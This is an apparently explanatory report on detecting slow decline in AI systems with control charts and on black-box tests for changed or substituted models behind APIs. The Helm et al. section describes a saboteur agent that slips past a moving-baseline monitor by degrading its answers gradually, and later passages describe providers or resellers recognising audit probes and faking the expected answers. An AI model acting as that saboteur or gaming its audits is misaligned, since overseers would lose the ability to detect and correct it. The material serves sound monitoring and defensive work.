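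In machine learning, a change in the data that a model works on is usually called concept drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off: small windows catch sudden drift better but may miss gradual change, while large ones may miss rapid change. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), most detectors use sliding windows and most detection research deals with abrupt drift. A team that installs a standard drift detector will therefore probably get one designed for sudden changes.

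If the baseline is fixed, the gap between it and the current score keeps growing. The average score crosses a limit three standard deviations below 58 in week 16, when the system has lost 8 points. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) with k = 0.5 and h = 4, both in standard deviations, detects the decline earlier. It starts to rise in week 3, when the expected shortfall first exceeds k, and passes h in week 9.

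Real scores scatter around that average path, so a single bad week can set off the alarm early. With the scatter included, the fixed limit raises its alarm after 11 or 12 weeks on average, and about 80% of the time it does so between weeks 7 and 15. The CUSUM takes about 8 weeks on average and usually raises its alarm between weeks 6 and 11. Its advantage is therefore three or four weeks rather than seven, and it raises false alarms more often, one every 340 weeks compared with one every 740 for the fixed limit.

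Published tables give similar delays for a drift close to the example's 0.19σ a week. For a drift of 0.178σ per reading, Knoth's *xDshewhartrunsrules.arl* lists an average of 12.4 readings to an alarm on a Shewhart chart. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* gives an average of 9.3 for an EWMA chart with the same rate of false alarms.

### Shifting baselines in fisheries

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a human version of the moving baseline, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks it saw at the start of its career as normal. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. If stocks fall by 30 per cent per generation, only 34 per cent of the fish remain after three generations, but each generation has seen a loss of 30 per cent.

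Researchers have since looked for it by asking people of different ages about the same place. In Arraial do Cabo, a Brazilian fishing town, 73 per cent of older beach-seine fishermen recognised one shark species as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there (*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*).

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of this kind. Older people had higher baselines in 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction. The pattern was strongest for depleted natural resources, mostly fish, at 22 of 23 measures, and weaker for climate change, at 24 of 31.

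These studies share a weakness, since they compared age groups at a single time instead of following the same people over the years. Older people may also misremember the past as better than it was, though Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, because the environment had deteriorated in almost all the places studied. They also suspect that some fisheries researchers who found no effect of age never published their results.

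Other evidence is mixed. In *Shifting headlines?*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2019) collected 266 news articles from 1869 to 2015 about "giant" or "monster" fish and compared each fish with the largest known of its species. The fish that made headlines became smaller over time among whale sharks, manta rays and similar species, but not among ocean gamefish, possibly because anglers keep official records of the largest gamefish.

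*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* found the syndrome in the British public's perceptions of birds. But when researchers interviewed 44 people who manage or monitor birds in England, experience had no significant effect on what they thought current, maximum or target numbers were. They may have been relying on survey counts rather than memory. If so, a written record can prevent the problem, as long as people still compare new results with its oldest entries.

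### Resetting the reference after an alarm

Monitoring software can lose track of a decline even when it keeps a full record. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah et al., 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a program that regularly tests whether a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts have changed. After each alarm, the program makes its latest sample of answers the new baseline, so later tests don't measure the total change since the original one.

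Resetting the baseline after each alarm is sensible for dating changes, because each change then causes one alarm instead of a new one at every test, but it can hide a slow decline. For example, a team's pass rate drops from 58 to 55 per cent. The team investigates, decides that it can live with the 3-point loss, and lets the software reset the baseline. Over the next year, the same thing happens three more times. The system now passes 46 per cent, so it has lost 12 points, or about a fifth of the tasks it used to pass. Because the log lists four separate 3-point losses, the team has accepted the whole decline without ever considering it as a 12-point loss.

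If every alarm replaces the baseline, frequent alarms make the baseline almost as short-lived as last week's score. In November 2025, nearly every sample that Stability Monitor took from the provider DeepInfra set off an alarm and replaced the baseline.

The program keeps the same prompts after an alarm and stores all its samples, so its operators could also compare the newest sample with the first one without sending the model extra requests.

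### Keeping two baselines

A team can avoid most of these problems by keeping both the original baseline and a recent one. Comparing current performance with the original measures the total decline. Once that decline has set off an alarm, the alarm can't signal a new change, so the team needs the recent baseline to detect it.

Suppose the system's score has drifted from 58 to 48 per cent over 20 weeks when a server fault lowers it by another 8 points. The CUSUM against the original baseline passed its limit months ago, so the fault doesn't visibly change the alarm. If the latest week is compared with the previous four instead, the expected gap rises from 1.25 points to about 9, or just over three standard errors.

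The team has to act on that second alarm quickly. If a stable system's score suddenly drops by 8 points and stays there, the gap from a four-week reference is 8 points in the first week, then 6, 4, 2 and 0 in the following weeks.

The team also needs to set, in advance, a limit on total loss from the original baseline. With a limit of 5 points, the second of the four 3-point drops would have brought the total loss to 6 points and forced a decision about all of it. Keeping the old reference takes few resources. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which applies both kinds of reference to monitoring large datasets, describes the fixed version as needing substantially less computation.

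The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of pupils across the United States, has two baselines. Its main test has trends going back to 1990 in mathematics and 1992 in reading, while an older long-term trend test allows direct comparison with the early 1970s. According to the National Assessment Governing Board, the two trend lines do not quite match where they overlap. An AI team that uses different probes for its old and recent baselines will probably see small disagreements too.

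### When a fixed baseline goes out of date

A fixed baseline is useful only while a given score reflects the same level of ability. Leaked probes, updated graders and changes in the outside world can all change the score when ability has not changed. For example, if a probe requires an agent to find a price on a website, a redesign of the site can make the agent fail even though it is as capable as before.

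Improvements can also hide later declines. If an upgrade raises the pass rate from 58 to 70 per cent, a chart that still uses 58 as its reference will not flag a fall back to 60.

Slow decline is hardest to detect in a system that is supposed to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that asked each other questions and stored the replies in memory. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time. Agents that did not update their memories soon scored about 20 per cent on those 10, no better than chance. Agents that updated them scored much higher, so a healthy agent in this environment had to keep changing its answers.

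The researchers summarised all the agents' answers at each step as a single number and plotted it on two control charts. The first chart used steps 100 to 300 as a fixed baseline and raised repeated alarms as the agents learned. The second used the previous 200 steps as its baseline and stayed mostly within its limits.

In the next test, one agent acted as a saboteur. From step 400, it answered a growing share of questions with a meaningless stock phrase, up to 75 per cent. The moving chart clearly detected the sabotage when this rise took 10 steps. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits drifted along with the sabotage and the chart showed little sign of it. The other agents' accuracy fell slowly and stayed down.

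A moving chart calculates (new value − window average)/window spread. If every value in the window has shifted by the same amount as the new one, the shift cancels out. Helm and colleagues prove that a lasting shift can therefore raise the chance of an alarm only until it fills the window. After that, the chance is the same as if there had been no shift.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can still miss a slow decline if its reference is a moving window. The chart keeps the total it accumulated while the shift was entering the window, but a saboteur can prevent any total from accumulating by keeping each step below k, the allowance the chart subtracts from each deviation. If the reference is fixed, the chart adds up changes from legitimate learning along with those from sabotage.

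Helm and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a saboteur can always shift a moving chart's readings by any amount up to a ceiling without noticeably raising the chance of an alarm. The saboteur does this by spreading a fixed number of bad answers over enough windows that the change within each is negligible. The researchers acknowledge that one assumption, that readings are independent and stable in normal operation, fails in their own simulation. But unintended slow decline would escape a moving chart in the same way.

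They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every slow saboteur. That is plausible for a chart that shows only how much behaviour has changed. But a team that knows some of the right answers can also check whether the system is getting those questions wrong more often. In the simulation, 40 of the 50 questions had permanent answers. An agent had no legitimate reason to get worse at them, so a fixed baseline for accuracy on those questions would not have penalised learning. For a system that is meant to learn, the team should keep a set of tasks whose answers cannot change and chart them separately.

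### Replacing probes

Replacing worn-out probes can make performance appear to decline when it hasn't. American education officials met this problem when NAEP's 1986 reading results showed steep drops among some pupils. A panel of experts blamed changes in the test's design and administration, but one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued that the declines were real (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). Education Week (1990) reported that a later analysis concluded that asking the 1984 questions in a different context had probably caused the drop, though its results were "not fully understood". Zwick (1992) describes the changes as seemingly insubstantial and attributes only part of the drop to them.

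The 1990 report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended using new questions in two consecutive assessments before counting them towards long-term trends.

A monitoring team that is replacing its probes can run the old and new sets together for several weeks. Suppose the old set had a baseline of 58 per cent and averages 55 during the overlap, while the new set averages 47. The new set is 8 points harder, so its baseline should be 58 − 8, or 50. If the team records 47 as normal, the new baseline will hide the 3 points that the system has already lost.

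The old and new task sets have to run in the same weeks, so that any change in the system affects both equally. With 350 tasks a week from each set, a four-week overlap gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the difference in difficulty, and a twelve-week overlap reduces that to 1.1. These errors accumulate, so after four replacements with four-week overlaps, the standard error of the link to the original baseline is 3.8 points.

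Subtraction works only if the scores on both sets of probes are near the middle of the scale. Suppose a system's score on the old probes has fallen from a baseline of 97 to 95, and it now scores 47 on a new, harder set. Subtraction gives the new set a baseline of 49, two points above its current score. But a fall from 97 to 95 cuts the odds of success by 41 per cent, and the same cut would lower a score on the harder set from 60 to 47. The better baseline is therefore 60, although scores as high as 97 and 95 give only a rough estimate of it. It is safer to replace probes before they become that easy.

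Leaked probes make the link misleading. In an earlier example, a system's pass rate on unseen tasks had dropped from 70 to 55 per cent, but leaks kept its total score at 71. The system would score 55 on a clean replacement set of equal difficulty. Linking through the leaked set gives a baseline of 70 − 71 + 55, or 54, so the new chart starts a point above normal and permanently hides the 15-point loss. Linking through only the probes that did not leak gives the correct baseline of 70. This is another reason to keep a quarter of the probes locked away.

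### When to record a new baseline

A new baseline is legitimate if the team can name the event that changed what counts as normal performance, and if that event would have justified a new baseline whether the score had risen or fallen.

| Event | New baseline? | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The team adopts an announced new model version | Yes | Run both versions on the same probes and record the difference |
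| The team changes its own prompt, tools or grader | Yes | Run the old and new arrangements side by side |
| A website that the probes use has changed | For the affected probes only | Repair or replace them, with an overlap if possible |
| The score has risen and stayed up | Yes, once the team knows why | Check for leaks and a lenient grader |
| The score has fallen for no known reason | No | Keep investigating and leave the alarm on |
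| The score has been steady at a lower level for a month | No | Report the total loss against the original baseline |

An announced upgrade justifies a new baseline, but the new version may be worse than the old one. If it scores 4 points lower, the new chart will start at that lower level and show no decline, so the team should keep recording the 4 points as a loss against the original baseline. Xie adds that after a detected break, guarantees calculated under the old conditions may need to be suspended and rebuilt. A monitoring team's alarm limits and false-alarm rates are therefore provisional until the new baseline period ends.

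The person who approves a change to the baseline should be responsible for the results of the system's work, such as the head of the department that processes the invoices. It should not be the engineer who responds to the alarms, or anyone whose own change to the system may have caused the decline. The approval should state the date, the reason, the old and new averages, and the total change since the first baseline. Including the total makes it difficult to approve several small losses without noticing their sum.

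### Has the model changed, or the measurement?

When a score falls, the team can check whether the measurement has changed. It can regrade the stored answers from the baseline period with today's grader and run today's probes on a reference system.

A good reference system is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The team keeps a copy and runs it on its own machine with the same software every time. A dated model version behind a provider's endpoint is a weaker choice because the provider can still change the hardware or numerical precision. The reference should also pass roughly as many tasks as the monitored system does. If a weak model never reaches a web page that has changed, the change won't affect its score.

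| Old answers, graded again | Reference system | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | Same score | The monitored system has changed |
| Same score | Lower score | The tasks, the web pages or the test machine have changed |
| Lower score | Lower score | The grader has changed |
| Lower score | Same score | The grader has become stricter about something particular to the monitored system's answers |

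More than one thing can change at once. If the monitored system falls from 58 to 52 per cent while the reference falls from 60 to 56 and the old answers still get the same score, about 4 of the 6 points probably come from the tasks or the test machine. With 350 tasks a week on each system, the remaining 2 points have a standard error of 3.7, so one week of results isn't enough to tell whether the monitored system has declined. Four weeks would reduce the standard error to 1.9. Subtracting the reference's change adds its random variation to the system's own, so it is usually better to base the alarm on the system's own score and use the reference to investigate.

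Other providers of the same model can serve as a partial reference. Stability Monitor's website compares each provider's answers with the pooled answers of the others. But Leshin and colleagues point out that their measure detects individual outliers rather than shifts that affect all providers. If they all install the same faulty update in the same week, none of them will stand out.

For free text, the team can also have the same people grade old and new answers together. It might mix 100 answers from the baseline period with 100 recent answers to the same prompts, remove the dates, and present them in random order. Human standards drift too, so if the team compared this month's grades with grades from a year ago, it couldn't tell whether the answers or the graders had changed.

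## Testing whether a model behind an API has changed

A customer who suspects that a provider has altered a model can't inspect its weights, system prompt or servers. The customer can only send requests to the endpoint's API (application programming interface) and read the answers. Quality probes can be run this way, but they cost too much to run every hour on many endpoints. DailyBench, a public tracker, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. They calculate that sending 100 multiple-choice algebra questions to GPT-4.1 every hour would cost $332 a year. At that price, testing the 189 endpoints they went on to monitor would cost about $63,000 a year.

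Tests that only detect change take much less work because nobody has to check whether the answers are right. The tests just have to determine whether today's answers come from the same probability distribution as earlier ones.

The provider's own labels can't replace such a test. OpenAI returns a system_fingerprint field with some responses and describes it as identifying the configuration that served the request. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent one prompt with fixed settings to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 and recorded 69,600 of these values. The dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 different values. The steadiest name, also a dated version, returned 37, and its most common value appeared in only 18.8 per cent of responses.

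Customers can't use a label that changes this often to check whether they still have the model they tested. The changes also don't prove that the model's behaviour kept changing, because the label's value also depends on servers and software. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from June to December 2025 and detected no change in its output. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

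### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of answers to the same prompts. One comes from the endpoint today and the other from a reference, which can be the same endpoint at an earlier date or a copy of an open-weight model on the tester's own machine.

The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

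average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose the answers are one token long, and the model used to answer "cat" 70 per cent of the time and "dog" 30 per cent, but now gives each answer half the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two new answers match with probability 0.50, and so do an old and a new answer. The discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. For an unchanged model, it is zero on average.

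A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the observed discrepancy. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates the discrepancy, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of a change.

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia text for up to 50 tokens each, and collected an average of ten answers per fragment. They altered five models by rounding the weights or by adding a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text. When false alarms were limited to 5 per cent, the test's median chance of detecting an alteration was 77.4 per cent. It was much worse at distinguishing a model with 32-bit weights from the same model with 16-bit weights.

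The test could also detect further training on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test compared the model's continuations of Wikipedia text. Training for one purpose also changes unrelated answers, so the cheaper tests can use prompts that have nothing to do with the customer's work.

In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine providers that served Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which had disclosed that it rounded some weights, passed every test. Either the rounding was too mild for the test to detect, or the tested endpoints didn't use it.

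### Tracking log probabilities

A sampled token carries little information. If a model's chance of starting its answer with "Hello" falls from 60 to 58 per cent, a tester would need about 9,500 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the endpoint returns log probabilities, the tester can see the change directly as a fall from −0.51 to −0.54.

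The difficulty is that these numbers fluctuate between identical requests, mainly because the size of the batch affects rounding. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average them. Their method sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. It does this N times on each of two dates and calculates

S = the average, over all recorded tokens, of |mean log probability on date 1 − mean log probability on date 2|

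Suppose "Hello" goes from −0.51 to −0.54, "It" from −1.60 to −1.52 and "Hi" from −2.30 to −2.36. The differences are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.06, so S, their average, is 0.057. If a token is missing from one response's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list. A permutation test then converts S into a p-value.

To compare methods, the researchers built TinyChange, a collection of 58 altered copies of each of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some copies on 1 to 512 conversations, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest.

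They scored each method by the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of real changes detected against the false alarm rate at every alarm threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with an altered copy gives a higher S than a randomly chosen comparison of the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

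| Method | Area under the curve | 95% interval | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower cost. The methods differ more in their sensitivity to very small changes. Log probabilities reliably revealed the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions required the deletion of one in 16 and model equality testing required half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute and barely changes the weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed them about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step.

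The $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour, so a test with ten new responses uses ten hours of data. Collecting ten responses every hour would cost only about $1.40 a year.

An area under the ROC curve of 0.915 is weak evidence that a test suits continuous monitoring, because it averages over thresholds that include ones with far too many false alarms. A team that tests every hour and accepts one false alarm a year needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent. TinyChange compared each original model with itself 1,000 times, which is too few to measure a rate that low.

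For live endpoints, the researchers chose a much stricter rule. For more than four months in 2025, they queried 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour and compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the recorded tokens have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. They still found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect fixed weights to behave the same way every month.

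This rule uses a moving baseline, so it can miss gradual changes. If a shift of 6 were spread evenly over 30 days, consecutive days would differ by only about 0.2, well below the limit.

### Prompts balanced between two tokens

Most endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which uses prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied.

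Before picking a token, a model gives each candidate a score. If we ignore all but the top two tokens, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the gap between their scores and T is the temperature. The table shows the effect of a small change to the model that widens d by 0.01.

| Gap between the top two scores | Leader's share at T = 1 | At T = 0.1 | At T = 0.001 |
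|---|---|---|---|
| Tie: 0 becomes 0.01 | 50% → 50.25% | 50% → 52.5% | 50% → 99.995% |
| Clear lead: 2 becomes 2.01 | 88.08% → 88.18% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Each answer provides evidence of roughly p(1 − p) × (change in gap)²/T², where p is the leading token's share. If the top two tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is ¼ at any temperature, so the evidence grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token has a clear lead, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T², so the evidence approaches zero. For the tied prompt, detecting the change would take about 300,000 answers at T = 1 but only a handful at T = 0.001.

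Limited numerical precision makes exact ties between the most likely first tokens fairly common, though they would otherwise be almost impossible. Rounding differences between batches can also change which token the model outputs when two are nearly tied. To find prompts that produce these ties and near-ties, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It then collects 50 answers to each of these prompts as the baseline.

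Each later check takes three new answers to each of five border prompts. If the model has changed, it will usually give the same token all three times for a given prompt. One prompt would be poor evidence, because an unchanged model that splits evenly between two tokens also gives three matching answers 25 per cent of the time. The probability that this happens on all five prompts is about one in a thousand. B3IT calculates the total variation distance between the old and new answers to each prompt and averages it over the five prompts. A change from an even split to a single token gives a value of 0.5.

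On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an area under the curve of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at the same price. On models given a single step of further training, B3IT scored 0.87. Each request costs about the same as in log probability tracking, but each B3IT check uses 15 requests.

The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.9 in the log probability study. B3IT's sample consisted of cheap endpoints and its rule for counting changes was different, so the higher rate doesn't show that endpoints became less stable. Checking one of these endpoints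 hourly would cost an average of $0.52 a year.

B3IT has several requirements that newer models often don't meet. In a survey of 131 endpoints, 78 per cent had at least one border prompt among the 2,000 tried. Two endpoints failed because Amazon's service hid the model's reasoning, so the testers couldn't see its first token. Some models no longer let customers choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, and it lists the same restriction for Claude Opus 4.7. Customers also can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI, so the first visible token may come after long and expensive hidden reasoning.

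Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many providers' endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it. The difference is unexplained, and mathematically, behavior should change smoothly as the temperature approaches zero. The baseline and all later checks should therefore use exactly the same temperature setting.

### Comparing answers as vectors

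Stability Monitor needs neither log probabilities nor border prompts, and it uses the same prompts for every endpoint. Each round consists of 800 short requests. The program converts the first token of each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar tokens close together, and compares the new vectors with the baseline's by their energy distance:

2 × average distance between the samples − average distance within the baseline − average distance within the new sample

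In the earlier example, where "cat" fell from 70 to 50 per cent, the energy distance is 0.08 times the distance between the vectors for "cat" and "dog". A shift between similar tokens, such as "Yes" and "yes", therefore counts for less than an equal shift between unrelated ones. The program adds up the distances for all prompts, calculates a p-value with a permutation test, and combines the p-values from successive rounds using e-values.

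Leshin and colleagues report that most rounds finish within ten minutes and that each request is typically limited to about ten output tokens. At the GPT-4.1 prices in the TinyChange study, output alone would cost up to 10 cents a round, or about $840 a year for hourly rounds. In practice, the program runs every few hours.

Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on models running on their own server. In each test, they let it complete a few hourly rounds and then made one change. They switched to a different model family, a newer version, or different serving software, rounded the weights to 8 bits, or lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The monitor flagged each of the first four changes in the next round, but it took 18 rounds, or 14,400 requests, to flag the temperature change.

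That delay is understandable. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the probability of the higher-scoring token only from 81 to 84 per cent. One round can't reliably distinguish such a small shift from chance, so the evidence has to accumulate over several rounds, as in a CUSUM chart.

The monitor raised no false alarms in these trials, but the trials were short, and the way it accumulates evidence may be flawed. Every round compares a new sample with the same baseline sample. If the baseline happens to contain too many "cat" answers, every later round will seem to have too few, so the p-values aren't independent.

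Comparing every new sample with the same baseline makes the differences correlated. When the baseline and each new sample are the same size, half the variance of each difference comes from the baseline, so any two rounds' differences have a correlation of 0.5. If a tester averages 18 such differences and treats them as independent, the true standard error is about three times the assumed one, and a test meant to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time gives them about 52 per cent of the time.

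E-values don't automatically solve this. Multiplying them is safe only if each new one has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier results, and an unlucky baseline can violate that condition. Averaging them is safe for a single check at a fixed time, however they depend on each other, but not for repeated checks. Leshin and colleagues cite general methods without giving the formula they used, so the program's long-run rate of false alarms is uncertain. The most reassuring practical result is that the monitor rated the Kimi K2 endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's maker, as completely stable while raising alarms about other providers of the same model.

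A larger baseline reduces the problem. When the baseline has ten times as many answers as each round, the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.09. B3IT compares 50 baseline answers with 3 new ones per prompt, which gives a correlation of about 0.06. A team can also run the whole procedure for a few months on a reference system it controls and count the alarms.

### What providers confirmed

Testers of live endpoints have no record of when changes happened, so they can check an alarm only if the provider gives them information, which has rarely happened.

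| Provider | What the test detected | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|
| Parasail | A change in December 2025 (Stability Monitor) | Confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed |
| Together AI | A change to Mistral 7B in January 2026 (B3IT) | Its public changelog lists a redirect to a different model, Ministral 3 14B |
| Lambda | Suspected changes (log probabilities) | Replied that it could not share details |
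| Nebius | Suspected changes (log probabilities) | Replied that it could not share details, but that it makes changes regularly |
| xAI, Fireworks | Suspected changes (log probabilities) | No reply |

Two more of the eight B3IT detections may have occurred because Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud replaced the same DeepSeek model with a newer version. Together AI had announced in January that it was redirecting its own copy of that model to a newer version.

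These cases show that the tests can detect real events, but there are too few cases to estimate how many alarms are false. Nebius's reply makes the alarms on its endpoints more plausible but doesn't confirm any particular one. Announcing a change doesn't help customers who never read the changelog. In the Together AI case, a program that requested Mistral 7B kept running and got answers from a model with twice as many weights.

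### From a change to a decline

Even a large change is not necessarily a decline. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on a set of programming problems. Distance accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences between pairs of endpoints. Some pairs were far apart because both models failed, but in different ways.

Some detected changes are nearly harmless. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Parasail's new hardware may not have affected the quality of its answers either.

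The tests can also miss a decline. Three of the four use only the first token, so they could miss it if a provider shortened answers at busy times by adjusting when the model stops.

### When the provider can recognise the test

An hourly request containing only the letter "x" and limited to one output token doesn't look like ordinary use, so a provider could recognise it and either send it to the old model or return the old model's stored log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to a provider's reputation, if anyone found out, would outweigh the benefit. That argument is reasonable for established companies but weaker for an anonymous reseller.

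Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no set of probes can detect a change if the provider has tuned the new system to give the old answers to those probes. A tester can make such tuning harder by hiding the probes among normal requests and sending them from different accounts and locations.

The alternative is attestation, in which the provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer together with a code identifying the exact weights and settings. The code changes if any of these change. Attestation would establish the model's identity far more firmly than probing, but it requires the provider's cooperation, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that the infrastructure for it doesn't yet exist at commercial scale.

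Providers can also withdraw the information a test depends on. When Chauvin and colleagues surveyed OpenRouter in 2025, only 23 per cent of reachable endpoints returned log probabilities. On 24 September that year, OpenAI began requiring GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter to set a limit of at least 16 output tokens, which could raise the yearly cost of hourly sampling from $0.14 to about $1.70.

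Losing access to log probabilities entirely matters more. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports losing them after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes the error message returned when users request them from reasoning models. Kim and Lee's *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* suggests how much testers lose, based on the related problem of telling whether an endpoint serves a descendant of a known model without choosing the prompts. One log probability per token was enough for useful screening, and without it the signal disappeared.

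A team that relies on log probabilities should also store ordinary text answers from the same dates. If the provider stops returning log probabilities, the team can still compare new answers with the old ones.

### Auditing resellers

Resellers, also called relays, offer many companies' models through a single endpoint, and a dishonest one can charge for an expensive model while serving a cheap one. Comparing the endpoint with its own past is little help in detecting this. If the reseller has served the wrong model since the first day, the record will look stable. *KBF* (2026), which presents another method of auditing resellers, points out that relays often switch suppliers and settings, so comparisons with the past would raise too many alarms.

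The reference has to be the genuine model's official endpoint. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing to compare three unofficial resellers with official endpoints. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both differed significantly from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a reseller as honest, because the test covers only the questions in the sample.

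The newest method, from October 2026, is also one of the simplest. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Different models tend to favour different options. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the official endpoint, then 50 to each from the reseller.

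A chi-squared test gives one p-value per prompt by measuring how far the observed counts are from those expected if both endpoints had the same output distribution. The method converts each p-value p to tan(π(½ − p)), averages the five results, and converts the average back into a single p-value. Very small p-values become very large numbers, so one prompt that shows a difference can make the combined p-value small even if the other four show none. If four prompts give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005.

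The researchers tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 current models as another. Even for the hardest pair, in which Tencent's Hy3 was substituted for GLM-5.3, the average p-value was about 0.005. In a closer test of four of the claimed models, the audit was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time. Each audit of these four cost $0.003 to $0.048, plus a one-off $0.06 to $0.96 to collect the official model's answers. The official model can change too, so an auditor should collect those answers again from time to time.

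A failed audit doesn't prove fraud. Miao and colleagues kept the genuine model and changed only its settings or hidden instructions. When they told DeepSeek's model to answer in lower case or in a particular format, it failed at least 99 per cent of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more robust and still passed at least 69 per cent of audits after minor changes. A reseller that adds an undisclosed system prompt isn't delivering exactly what it advertises, but selling a different model is a worse offence.

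The same answers can help identify a substitute. In simulations built from stored answers, ten responses per prompt were enough to pick the right model out of 15 candidates 99.9 per cent of the time. If the reseller sends half of its requests to the substitute, 50 responses per prompt give an estimate of that share with a typical error of 6 percentage points, and 200 reduce the error to 3.

These estimates assume that the reseller treats audit requests like any other requests. A reseller that recognises the five prompts could forward them to the genuine model and pass every time. *KBF* also cites an attack named GhostPrint, which trains a cheaper model to imitate the answers used in such audits to identify the genuine model.

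### Choosing a test

The choice of test depends mainly on what the endpoint returns. Log probabilities are the best option where they are available, and B3IT is the cheapest substitute if the customer can set the temperature to zero and see the first token. Where neither method is possible, comparing samples of text still works but needs more requests. Costs in the table are at the GPT-4.1 prices above, except for model equality testing's single audits and the reseller audit.

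| Test | Access needed | Cost | Sensitivity | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, and a reference sample | Under $1 per audit; $146 a year for hourly sampling | Detects most rounding and watermarks; weak on very small changes | 16-bit versus 32-bit weights; prompts outside the sample |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | One step of ordinary further training | LoRA; changes after the first token; slow change if the reference moves |
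| B3IT | First token, at a temperature of zero | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Nearly equal to log probabilities | Hidden reasoning; models without a temperature setting; endpoints with no border prompts |
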